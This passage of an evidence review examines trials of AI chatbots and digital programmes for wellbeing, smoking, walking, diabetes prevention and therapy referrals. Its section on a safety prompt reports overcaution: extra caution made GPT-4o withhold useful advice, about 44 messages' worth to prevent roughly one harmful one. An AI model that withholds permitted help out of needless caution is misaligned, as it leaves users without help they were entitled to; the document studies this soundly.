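If this many people follow an assistant's advice, users lose more when it withholds useful advice. But nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have said they followed the advice to please the researchers. Someone advised to exercise could also have truthfully reported following the advice after a single walk. Participants had spent 20 minutes on a problem they chose themselves, so their uptake is weak evidence of how many people would act on an unrequested remark about alcohol.

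### What the null result excludes

Right after the conversation, wellbeing was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, which is unsurprising because the advice groups had been discussing their problems. By the follow-up it was only 0.02 points lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. One point is roughly one standard deviation, so the results are consistent with at most a very small advantage of personal advice over a chat about hobbies.

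At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored slightly higher (by 0.05 points) than those whose chatbot did not. But they were no better off than the hobby group, so the personal information may only have offset a small negative effect of dwelling on a problem.

The result is precise, but it only compares groups that both talked to an AI. If a friendly conversation about anything improves wellbeing, both groups could have benefited equally and the comparison would still show no difference. Wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large shared benefit less likely. But without a group that had no conversation, it is unknown whether people would otherwise have felt slightly worse by then. The paper's full title says that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a stronger claim than this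 design can support.

The trial also covered only one session, with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. More capable models have since replaced it, although being better at mathematics or coding doesn't necessarily make a model's advice on loneliness more useful. Repeated use might also have different effects. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure changed their views of its competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. This suggests that people's responses to a first conversation are a poor guide to their responses to a fifth. But the study mainly examined attitudes to AI and willingness to confide in it, so it can't show whether five sessions improve wellbeing where one does not.

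At the follow-up, people who had followed GPT-4o's advice felt better than those who had ignored it, by 0.11 points. This doesn't show that the advice helped, because the corresponding gap in the hobby group was larger, at 0.17 points. People who are ready to change something may be both more likely to act on a suggestion and more likely to feel better anyway.

### What the safety prompt cost

The table shows the effect of each change to the prompt, averaged over the other two changes. Luettgau and colleagues used a separately prompted copy of GPT-4o to count how many of the chatbot's messages contained advice. The figures in the first column are their estimates, interpreted as percentage points.

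| Change to the prompt | Messages containing advice | People who said they followed it | Wellbeing at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-oriented instructions | 4 points fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Request for concrete steps | 2 points more | No clear change | No clear change |
| Personal information | No clear change | 4 points more | 0.05 higher |

The safety prompt made GPT-4o give less advice, even though its replies were about seven words longer on average. The reduction was greater when the researchers had also asked the model for concrete steps, when it would otherwise have given the most advice.

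A separate AI system checked every message for harmful advice before the participant could see it, and GPT-4o had to replace any message that was flagged. People later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. The safety prompt did not measurably reduce how often GPT-4o wrote them.

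This trial is direct evidence of what users lose when an assistant is only required to avoid harm. The researchers randomly varied the instructions and kept the model the same, so the fall in advice was caused by the extra caution. Most other evidence on lost benefits comes from comparing people who got help with people who got none, and then guessing how much of that help an assistant would have withheld.

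GPT-4o wrote potentially harmful messages at a rate of 0.09%, or about one in every 1,100. The safety prompt reduced the share of messages with advice by 4 percentage points, so over 1,100 messages it removed advice from about 44 to prevent at most about one potentially harmful message. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful message were dangerous enough and the lost advice were mostly minor, such as going to bed earlier.

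The comparison is weak evidence, partly because only 22 people were affected, which gave the trial little chance of detecting a real improvement in safety. If the safety prompt had halved the number of people exposed, the split might have been 14 to 7, and chance alone produces a gap that large fairly often. Luettgau and colleagues also report their statistics inconsistently. In their results, they report that a statistical model in which all prompts lead to harmful advice at the same rate fits better, but in their methods they give the same two scores the other way round.

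The harm filter classified 96% of test examples correctly, but the researchers had left out examples of moderate severity, which are the hardest to judge. The experts whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed, most of all about mental health. The 0.09% figure therefore suggests that GPT-4o rarely gave flagrantly bad advice, but it is weaker evidence that the advice was good.

The safety prompt also required more than avoiding harm. It told the model to check that it had understood the user, make decisions jointly and point to helplines. Questions and summaries may have replaced some of the lost advice, and a good counsellor might make the same exchange. However, one instruction closely resembles the problem in the CV conversation. It told the model not to stray far from the issue the user had raised, so a model that obeyed it would have helped with the man's job search without addressing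 his drinking.

Both versions also contained some instruction to keep the user safe, so the trial compares a light safety rule with a heavier one and can't measure what users lose by having any such rule. The filter was closer to a rule that only prevents harm, since it blocked particular messages and otherwise left the conversation alone, but it ran in every group. Filtering dangerous replies might preserve more useful advice than telling the model to be careful in every reply, but testing that would require a group without the filter.

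More specific instructions might also limit what users lose. In a pilot for their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional. They told it to stop and ran further pilots to check that the instruction had worked. A broad requirement to follow best practice is much harder to check and gives a model more reasons to hold back.

In this trial, giving less advice did not measurably reduce wellbeing, which makes sense if the advice had little effect on it. A similar cut to a coaching programme that works could reduce wellbeing more.

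### A year's access for new mothers

Twenty minutes may have been too short, but a year with a generative AI health chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression among pregnant women and new mothers either, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that the trial enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across 49 US states and the District of Columbia who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got the chatbot and half got a children's book every month.

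After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on an anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 points lower on a depression questionnaire, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on depression ran from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher, which rules out an average improvement as large as the 1.6 points that Mindsurf produced on a similar questionnaire. The groups also did not differ significantly in sleep, emergency visits, postpartum check-ups or use of effective contraception.

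The chatbot was almost certainly Rosie, from the University of Maryland. Power, a website that helps people find clinical trials, lists a Rosie trial with the same number of participants, the same length of follow-up and a book club as the control. The pilot study, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development from its own knowledge base. According to Maryland Today's *Pocket-Sized Support for New Parents*, these include questions about medication doses, breastfeeding and the signs of postpartum depression.

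Rosie mostly responds only when asked, much like an assistant that is only required to avoid harm. In the pilot, it did act unprompted when it detected a possible health emergency, sending the woman emergency contacts, and a clinical social worker got in touch within 24 hours. A mother who was slowly becoming depressed and didn't recognise it might never have asked the question that would have brought up the relevant answer. If the main trial used the same design, its null result is evidence that answering health questions on request does little for mental health, but it wouldn't have tested whether a chatbot that asked mothers how they were feeling would do more.

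Many of the women may also have had little distress to relieve. Around one in eight women have depressive symptoms during pregnancy or after birth, according to Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*. Suppose that one in eight participants was depressed, that Rosie lowered their scores by 5 points and that it did nothing for anyone else:

5 points × 1/8 ≈ 0.6 points

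An average improvement of 0.6 points is well within the trial's margin of error, so the trial could have missed a substantial benefit for the women who needed it most. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes the pilot of a Spanish-language version, in which the 30 participants started with low symptom scores.

In the main trial, women who used the chatbot more tended to sleep longer but also to be more anxious. Yesil points out that anxious women may have asked more questions, or the answers may have given them more to worry about. Since nobody randomised how much each woman used the chatbot, either explanation is possible.

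By contrast, Woebot, a chatbot built for mental health, helped with postpartum depression and anxiety in a randomised trial (Shroff, 2025, *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety*). Whether a chatbot answers questions or delivers a course of mental health support may therefore matter more than whether the user is a new mother.

### When gains and losses cancel out

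An average near zero can also arise because advice helps some people and hurts others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied this possibility by giving randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor built on GPT-4 and tracking their businesses. Their first working paper describes 640 entrepreneurs over five months, but a later account from the HBS AI Institute gives the number as just over 300.

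The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by just over 15%, while those struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small businesses' earnings vary so much.

Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but Otis and colleagues found that they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. An assistant that gives everyone equally reasonable ideas can therefore still make some of them worse off, and a check on the quality of its replies wouldn't reveal this. A developer who enforces a harm floor by looking only at what the assistant writes would miss this harm too.

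The Kenyan result is a good reason to look beyond the average in the UK trial, although it concerns profits rather than wellbeing, and differences between subgroups are easier to find by chance than a single overall effect. Luettgau and colleagues counted the people who moved from below to above the usual cut-off for possible depression or anxiety, or whose symptoms rose by at least 2 points. They made up around 6% to 8% of every group, including the hobby group. This is evidence that the advice did not badly harm a sizeable minority. It is weaker evidence against smaller harms, since 7% of the hobby group is fewer than 20 people. The count also leaves out problems such as a damaged friendship or an unwise resignation.

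### Which explanations the data can separate

Neither a lack of advice nor inaction seems likely to explain the UK result, because GPT-4o gave plenty of advice and most people said they had acted on it. Vagueness doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either, because asking for concrete steps made no difference to wellbeing. But people may have overstated how much they did, and the researchers graded the advice for harm but not for whether an expert would have expected it to work.

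Comparing the two null results slightly weakens two other explanations but rules out neither. In the UK trial, the control group also talked to an AI, so a benefit shared by both groups could have hidden the effect of advice. That can't explain the result for new mothers, whose control group received books. A single session may also have been too little to help the UK participants, but the trial of new mothers had a null result even with a year of access. Still, the mothers may not have used the tool regularly, and a question-and-answer tool is different from GPT-4o discussing someone's marriage.

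The trial's result may partly reflect how it measured wellbeing. The score combined 90 questions and was very stable from one survey to the next. If GPT-4o helped someone write a better job application, three weeks may have been too soon for it to lead to a job, let alone improve their sleep, mood and social life. A narrower measure, such as whether a person had solved the problem they brought, might have shown a benefit that the overall score missed.

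Mindsurf's trial required participants to be in distress, while the other two trials did not. Mindsurf also gave people exercises to practise over weeks, and its trial compared them with people on a waiting list. Any of these differences could explain why Mindsurf helped and a single conversation with GPT-4o did not.

The UK trial suggests that the effect term in the forgone benefit formula is close to zero for one-off advice to a broad group of adults, when the alternative is a pleasant chat with the same model. A single remark about drinking would therefore probably do little for the average user, even if he acted on it. The trial leaves open whether help works better when it goes to people who are struggling, or when someone checks back. To find out, researchers could recruit people with moderate distress and randomly assign them to one advice session, the same session with weekly check-ins,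 or no AI conversation.

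## Digital support for quitting smoking, walking more and preventing diabetes

Check-ins and reminders have a longer record with smoking, exercise and diet than with personal problems. Programmes for these habits contact people for weeks or months, which an assistant required only to avoid harm would not have to do. Researchers can also check many of the results with saliva tests, step counters and scales instead of relying on questionnaires. A text-message programme for British smokers roughly doubled the share who quit. The evidence for prompts alone is less encouraging. In the experiment that measured their effect most closely, it faded within six weeks.

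### Text messages for smokers

*Smoking cessation support delivered via mobile phone text messaging (txt2stop)* (Free, Knight and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) reports a trial of 5,800 smokers. The researchers advertised on the radio, on buses and in doctors' surgeries for people aged 16 or over who were willing to try to quit within a month. Half got the txt2stop programme, while the other half got a short text every two weeks about the importance of taking part in the trial. Everyone received the numbers of existing stop-smoking helplines and could use any other help.

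People in the txt2stop group chose a quit date within the next two weeks. They then received five messages a day for five weeks and three a week for another 26 weeks, about 250 in all. The messages told them to get rid of ashtrays and lighters, avoid places where they usually smoked and plan for difficult moments. An algorithm added personalized messages, for instance for smokers who had said they were worried about gaining weight. Smokers could also text "crave" to get an immediate distraction, or "lapse" after a slip to get three messages encouraging them to keep trying to quit. Smokers and professionals had helped write the messages in advance, so the software only had to choose among them.

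After six months, the researchers asked whether people had smoked more than five cigarettes since they began to abstain. Those who said no had their saliva tested for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. By this measure, 10.7% of the txt2stop group had quit, compared with 4.9% of the control group. The first rate is 2.2 times the second, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 2.7. The programme produced about one extra quitter for every 17 people who received it, or one for every 20 if everyone who dropped out went on smoking.

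Of the 542 people who said they had quit and sent in a saliva sample, 28% turned out to be smoking. Results may therefore be unreliable in any trial that takes people's word for what they did, including the UK trial of GPT-4o, in which three-quarters said they had followed the advice. The saliva test only detects smoking in the previous few days, so someone could have stopped just long enough to pass. But people in both groups could have done this, so it is unlikely to explain why one group did twice as well.

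As in the waitlist trials, the control group in txt2stop may have lost some motivation on learning that they had missed out. The helpline numbers were meant to reduce this problem. Almost the same share of each group (50% and 49%) used some other form of support during the trial, so the extra quitters can't have come from txt2stop sending more people to other services. Free and colleagues could not say which part of the programme helped people quit.

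About nine in ten people who received txt2stop were still smoking at six months. According to The Hospitalist, Derrick Bennett and Jonathan Emberson of Oxford University called the 10.7% quit rate low in an accompanying editorial, although the texts had doubled it. The programme also could not restart after a failed attempt, so a smoker who relapsed in week three kept receiving messages written for someone who was quitting.

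### Other programmes for smokers

Txt2stop did better than most programmes of its kind. Cochrane's *Can programmes delivered by mobile phones help people to stop smoking?* pools trials with at least six months of follow-up. Its 2019 edition, which covers research up to October 2018, includes 13 trials that compared automated texts with minimal support. On average, texts raised quit rates by 54%, with a margin of error from 19% to 100%, and results varied a good deal between trials. Adding texts to other support, such as counselling, raised quit rates by 59%, but in only 997 people. The 59% figure is closer to what an assistant could add for someone who already has help.

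Three trials with nearly 13,000 participants compared intensive messaging programmes with less intensive ones and found the same quit rate in both, with a margin of error of about 5% either way. Mindsurf's users also gained nothing measurable from three more months of access. A developer who wants to help smokers may need to send some messages, but has little reason to send as many as possible.

Cochrane found no evidence that smartphone apps helped people quit smoking, but the estimate was so imprecise that apps could have raised quit rates by half or cut them by a third. HealthDay's *Smartphone apps may boost smoking cessation* (2026) describes a newer review in which apps nearly tripled the rate of continuous abstinence at six months, compared with little or no support. That estimate comes from four studies with 1,402 participants, and the reviewers had low confidence in it.

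Some recent apps try to send help when a person needs it, which researchers call a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* reports a trial of one such app, Smart-T, against a standard quit-smoking app called QuitGuide in about 450 people. After 26 weeks, tests confirmed that 16.4% of Smart-T users and 10.0% of QuitGuide users had not smoked for the past week. The rates of continuous abstinence were 11.1% and 6.1%, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Because both groups had an app, the result is some evidence that better timing and tailoring add to ordinary digital advice. Self-reports again greatly overstated success, as 129 people said they had not smoked in the past week but tests confirmed this for only 60.

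### Randomising each prompt

Txt2stop could show that a package of messages worked, but not whether any particular message did. Klasnja et al. proposed a different kind of experiment, the micro-randomised trial, and argued that theories of behaviour rarely specify when to intervene in enough detail to program an app. A developer might learn from a theory that reminders help people exercise, but not whether to send one at noon on a rainy Tuesday.

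An ordinary trial randomises each person once. A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person again and again, each time the app could act. Researchers used this design to test HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, with 44 sedentary adults over six weeks. Participants wore a wristband that recorded their steps every minute, and they chose five times a day when the app could contact them. At each of those times:

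1. The app checked whether the person was available. If sensors showed that she was already walking, for example, it sent nothing.
2. If she was available, the app drew lots. It had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk, a 30% chance of suggesting a short break from sitting and a 40% chance of staying silent.
3. If it sent a suggestion, it adapted the wording to her circumstances, such as where she was.
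4. The wristband counted her steps over the next 30 minutes.

With five draws a day for 42 days, each participant could go through 210 small experiments. The effect at any decision time t is then

average steps in the next 30 minutes with a suggestion at t − average steps without one

among people who were available at t. *MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a guide to the statistics that uses HeartSteps as its main example, calls this a causal excursion effect. It measures what one departure from the schedule does, given all the prompts that people have already received. Because the same people supply both averages, a trial can detect such an effect with far fewer participants than txt2stop needed.

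Without a suggestion, participants took an average of 253 steps in the half hour. Over the whole study, a suggestion to walk added an average of 59 steps, an increase of 24%. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Together, the two kinds added an average of 35 steps, which could be due to chance.

The effects behind these averages declined steeply. At the start of the study, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps, more than doubling the count. If the effect then fell in a straight line, an average of 59 steps over six weeks implies that it reached zero by around the end of week four. This calculation is rough, because the decline may not have been linear, but it suggests that the prompts had most of their effect early. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a text initially added 729 steps to the day, and that gain also shrank.

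The decline may have happened because people got used to the prompts and began to ignore them, or because the app had succeeded in getting them to walk regularly. If participants had formed a habit of walking after lunch, they would have walked with or without a prompt, and the gap between prompted and unprompted half hours would have closed. HeartSteps had no group without the app, so the size of that gap can't show whether participants were ignoring the prompts or no longer needed them.

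In daily terms, the benefit was modest. The app suggested a walk about one and a half times a day, so the initial 271 steps per suggestion come to roughly 400 extra steps a day, or about four minutes of walking. The six-week average of 59 steps per suggestion comes to only about 90 a day, or about a minute. Some of those steps may have replaced ones that people would have taken an hour later, which the 30-minute count would miss. The sample was also small. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data, used 37 participants and excluded ten who had never interacted with the app.

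The successor to HeartSteps relies less on isolated prompts. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* outlines a year-long trial in which participants also plan their activity and set goals. This version of the app suggests a break from sitting only when someone has been still for 40 minutes.

### An AI coach against human coaches

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above the normal range but below the level for diabetes. The US Diabetes Prevention Program helps them eat better, move more and lose weight over a year. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 16 studies in which such programmes cut new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care. But there is only one recognised programme for every 45,000 Americans with prediabetes,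 and in one study just 2.4% of eligible adults took part. If software worked as well, many more people might get help.

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI app with human coaching. The researchers referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes either to the app, Sweetch, which came with a digital scale, or to remote human coaches, who held 16 weekly sessions and then met participants every two to four weeks. The table gives results after 12 months, including some details from a later review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

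| Outcome | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the overall target | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and were active for 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |

HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months. The last row covers only the 260 people whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start. To meet the overall target, a person had to achieve at least one of the last three results and keep HbA1c below 6.5%, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes.

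This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an existing one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the app if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. The estimated shortfall was 0.2 points and could plausibly have been as large as 8.2, so the app passed. A true shortfall of 8 points would mean the app helped about a quarter fewer people than the coaches did. The margin was generous, because an app that succeeded with only 17% of people would have been just within it.

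The trial had no group without coaching, which matters more than the margin. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an earlier trial that compared a different automated programme, Alive-PD, with usual care. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 points without it. Patients who got no digital coaching therefore came close, on average, to the 0.2-point fall that counted as success in the Sweetch trial. Some of the people in the table's last row would probably have succeeded without the app or a coach. The Sweetch trial is good evidence that the app can replace a remote coach, but it doesn't directly estimate how much either helps someone who would otherwise get no coaching.

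Sweetch collects data such as weight, steps, location and calendar entries, and tries to work out what is stopping the user. For example, if her calendar is full, it treats lack of opportunity as the obstacle. It then picks a notification to match the obstacle and checks whether she acts on it. It uses her response to adjust later messages through reinforcement learning, a method of training software by rewarding successful actions. Users can turn the notifications off but can't choose how often they come. Sweetch, too, is not a language model that discusses users' diets with them.

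This adaptive messaging is the app's main use of AI and its closest substitute for a coach, yet users preferred the scale. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 128 people who answered a survey at 12 months agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals. Only 29% agreed that notifications had helped, and slightly more disagreed. People can misjudge what influenced them, and a notification can work even if they don't open the app or remember the message later. Still, the AI may have contributed less than the trial's title suggests.

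Lalani and colleagues also found that people who opened the app on more than 175 days had about 2.6 times the odds of meeting the target as those who opened it on fewer than 50 days. The researchers don't treat this as cause and effect, because losing weight gives people a reason to keep checking the app.

### What the programmes have in common

The three programmes share a few mechanisms. The table compares the programmes with a general assistant that can hold a conversation but can't remember earlier ones or start a new one.

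| Mechanism | Txt2stop | HeartSteps | Sweetch | General assistant without memory or outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A quit date the smoker picks | More walking, with prompt times the user picks | Weight and activity goals that the app adjusts | Can help the user set one |
| Timely prompts | Scheduled texts | Up to five a day | Notifications timed by AI | None |
| Self-monitoring | The smoker reports cravings and lapses | Wristband | Scale, phone sensors and meal log | Whatever the user types that day |
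| Follow-up | About seven months | Six weeks | 12 months | None |

A goal turns a general wish into something a person can succeed or fail at on a given day. Prompts help because people forget their intentions, or remember them at the wrong moment. Monitoring shows them how far they are from the goal, and follow-up gives them a reason to try again after a bad week. People can set a goal and plan for obstacles in a conversation with an assistant. A smoker with a craving can also open an assistant, just as txt2stop's users could text "crave", and the assistant can respond to what he has written instead of sending a stock reply.

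The rest depends on memory or on permission to contact the user. An assistant that has memory but can't start a conversation could notice that a user is smoking less than last month, but only if he comes back and tells it. If it can send reminders but has no memory, the reminders can only be generic. Proper follow-up requires both, and accurate self-monitoring may also require permission to read data from a watch or a scale.

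The trials do not establish that each mechanism is necessary. HeartSteps isolated only one of the four, prompts, and their effect faded. No trial randomized users to txt2stop without the quit date or to Sweetch without the scale. The evidence supports a package that lasts for months, so a developer who added only push notifications to a general assistant would be copying the part with the least support.

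Users had also agreed to this contact. Smokers consented to txt2stop by sending a text, and HeartSteps users chose when to be contacted. If the man with the CV said he wanted to drink less, an assistant could ask whether he would like a message on Friday afternoons for the next two months, and stop when he told it to. His agreement would remove much of the worry about pestering. A requirement only to avoid harm permits that offer but gives a developer no reason to build the memory and scheduling it needs.

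### Pooled results for health chatbots

Txt2stop and HeartSteps did not hold conversations, so reviews of chatbots help check whether their results carry over to conversational tools. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials in people aged roughly 15 to 39. Chatbots improved health behaviours by 0.11 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.19, which would put the average user ahead of about 54% of people without a chatbot. The effect on mental distress was about three times as large, at 0.35 SD.

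The 0.11 SD estimate is an average across very different behaviours, including quitting smoking, coping with pain and practising mindfulness. A chatbot might help with one of these and not another, so the estimate is a poor guide to any single habit. It does suggest that changing what people do is harder than changing how they say they feel.

*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It reviews 43 studies, 33 of which measured changes in behaviour, and counts 120 separate comparisons. Of these, 98 favoured the chatbot, but only 43 showed an effect above 0.5 on the scales the studies used. Counting comparisons gives a small pilot as much weight as a large trial, and a study that measures ten outcomes counts ten times. Only 14 of the 43 studies were randomised, and studies that find no effect are less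 likely to be published, as also happens in research on nudges. For these reasons, Feng and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to the average effect, despite its narrower age range.

Fu and colleagues also sorted the chatbots by role, classing 27 as routine coaches, 12 as on-demand assistants and four as both. An assistant that is only required to avoid harm resembles the on-demand group, but the reviewers found no consistent pattern in how features such as length of use affected results. Only one of the 43 studies dealt with alcohol, so there is much less evidence for the kind of help the man with the CV might need than for help with smoking.

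Both reviews contain little evidence on current language models. Fu and colleagues stopped searching in March 2024 and Feng and colleagues in January 2025. In Feng and colleagues' review, chatbots that chose from prepared replies had reliable effects, while results for chatbots that generated their own replies were promising but inconclusive. The trial of a chatbot for new mothers doesn't fill this gap, because in most cases the chatbot apparently only responded to questions instead of setting goals with the women and checking their progress.

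### Why a small effect on smoking can matter more

An effect of 0.11 SD can still be valuable, even though it is much smaller than the 0.29 SD that Mindsurf produced, because standard deviations measure how far a group moves on a scale rather than how much people benefit. Most smokers who get help do not change at all, but a few change in a way that could add years to their lives.

To compare the two, it helps to turn 0.11 SD back into quitters. Researchers often convert a yes-or-no result into standard deviations with the formula

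effect in SD = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

where the odds of quitting are the share who quit divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio compares the two groups. An effect of 0.11 SD corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.22. If 4.9% of people would quit anyway, as in txt2stop's control group, that raises the rate to about 5.9%, or one extra quitter per 100 people.

Now suppose that half of the extra quitters relapse after the six-month check, and that the others gain five years of life on average. These are assumptions, not results from the trials:

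1 extra quitter per 100 × ½ × 5 years = 2.5 years of life per 100 people

Angelucci and colleagues credited Mindsurf with about 0.024 years of healthy life per woman over six months, or 2.4 years per 100 women. By these estimates, an effect of 0.11 SD on smoking is worth about as much as one of 0.29 SD on mood. Txt2stop's 5.8 extra quitters per 100 people would be worth about 14 years of healthy life. Cochrane's average effect, applied to the same starting rate, would be worth between 6 and 7 years.

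The comparison could easily shift. If Mindsurf's benefits lasted for two years instead of six months, they would exceed those of the weaker smoking programme. The years a quitter gains also come decades later, and some people would value them less than relief from depression now. On the other hand, the Mindsurf figure overstates the app's benefits, since it counts partial recoveries as full ones.

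Health services already pay for modest improvements in quit rates. Free and colleagues note that one-to-one counselling raises quit rates by 39% in relative terms, less than txt2stop did. Yet *The cost-effectiveness of smoking cessation support delivered by mobile phone text messaging* lists such counselling among treatments that cost the UK less than £20,000 for each additional year of life in full health. Free and colleagues made the txt2stop trial large enough to detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points because they thought even that would be important.

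This argument doesn't extend to every habit. An average of 90 extra steps a day over six weeks, with the gain shrinking during that time, is a small effect of little value. Smoking differs because it is so dangerous and because someone who quits for good keeps benefiting without further help. Many smokers also want help quitting. When txt2stop began, two-thirds of smokers in the UK said they would like to stop. But the trial enrolled only people who were willing to try within a month, and many users of a general assistant would not be ready yet.

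## Steering people toward professional help

Everyone in the txt2stop trial got the numbers of stop-smoking helplines. Similarly, an assistant that is only required to avoid harm can usually meet that requirement by showing a phone number when a user seems to be in danger. But many people who see the number never call it. Some fear that the police will turn up, and others don't think their problem is serious enough. An assistant could ask what is stopping them and try to help with that.

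In the main trial of this idea, 49% of people in crisis who had such a conversation later said they had used a crisis service, compared with 40% of those who saw only a list of services. A later trial of a similar conversation found no effect on whether people immediately contacted a helpline. The evidence is also incomplete for people who already want therapy and only have to fill out a form.

### A chatbot on the clinic's website

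People in England with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a public programme, by filling in a form on a local service's website. Some services have added a chatbot called Limbic to help with this. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, it collects the details the service requires, such as contact information and eligibility. It also asks about symptoms, using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning that services don't usually give people at referral.

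Patients can respond to Limbic by typing freely or pressing buttons. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* explains that the software uses their answers to estimate which conditions are most likely and to guide the rest of the conversation. Limbic then sends the clinic a summary. If someone reports suicidal intent, it immediately directs them to emergency services and alerts the clinic.

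In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Habicht and colleagues studied how the Limbic chatbot affected referrals. They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that kept an ordinary online form, as described in The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* They matched the two groups on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, then counted referrals in the three months before and after the launch.

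| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Limbic | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% more |
| With an online form | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% more |

The researchers give the first increase as 15%, which is the number of extra referrals divided by the later total instead of the earlier one. Based on the raw counts, the services with Limbic would have received about 32,500 referrals if they had grown as slowly as the others. The chatbot may therefore have brought in about 3,500 more people, or roughly 250 per service.

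Referrals rose most among people who often have trouble getting care. They increased by 40% among Black patients and 39% among Asian patients at the services with Limbic, compared with 4% and 8% at the others. Among non-binary patients, they nearly tripled at the services with Limbic and fell 5% at the others. Percentages can make changes in small groups look large, but the pattern matters because people from ethnic minorities in the UK are less likely than white people to receive psychological therapy (Sin, 2024, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*).

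Habicht and colleagues looked for an explanation in comments that 42,332 patients left at the end of the referral. Patients from gender minorities were more likely to mention that no human was involved. But as Sin points out, the ordinary form doesn't involve a human either, so this can't be the whole explanation. Asian and Black patients more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. If the questions helped them realise this, Limbic gave them information they needed to ask for help. The man with the CV may lack that information too. However, the comments averaged only 51 characters, and people who gave up halfway through the referral left none.

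### Why the Limbic study is not a randomised trial

Services were not randomly assigned to use Limbic. A manager who buys a chatbot may also be advertising more or working with local community groups, and either could raise referrals. Matching removes measured differences between services, such as waiting times, but not differences in managers' enthusiasm. The comparison services help rule out national trends, such as a seasonal rise in demand, because those would have affected both groups.

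The researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which people rated the Limbic chatbot above both a standard form and an interactive form without AI. But the participants were imagining that they needed a referral, so the experiment measured which tool they liked. A better test would randomly give visitors on a real clinic's website either the chatbot or the form and count how many finished. The company also has a stake in the answer, and *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* describes the study as the work of "our team at Limbic".

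Limbic probably increased referrals, given the large gap between the two sets of services. But everyone who used it had already found a clinic's website, so they had at least considered therapy. People often talk to a general assistant before that point, and some of them don't want professional help at all.

### Asking people why they won't call

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied people who were much harder to persuade. The trial took place on Koko, an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see those situations differently. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions of the app when they joined in August and September 2017. Software then checked each post for signs of serious, imminent harm, and three human moderators reviewed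 the uncertain ones. This process identified 1,580 people who might be in crisis.

Koko's bot first asked these people what was troubling them most. If they mentioned something like suicide or self-injury, it asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. Everyone then saw a list of crisis services for their country and problem. In the control group the conversation about getting help ended there, and people went back to using the app.

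In the treatment group, the bot continued:

1. It asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"
2. People who answered "very likely" went back to the app, because the researchers didn't want to delay them.
3. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch.
4. When someone tapped a reason, the bot acknowledged the concern and gave a few sentences of information about it. People who feared a visit from the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

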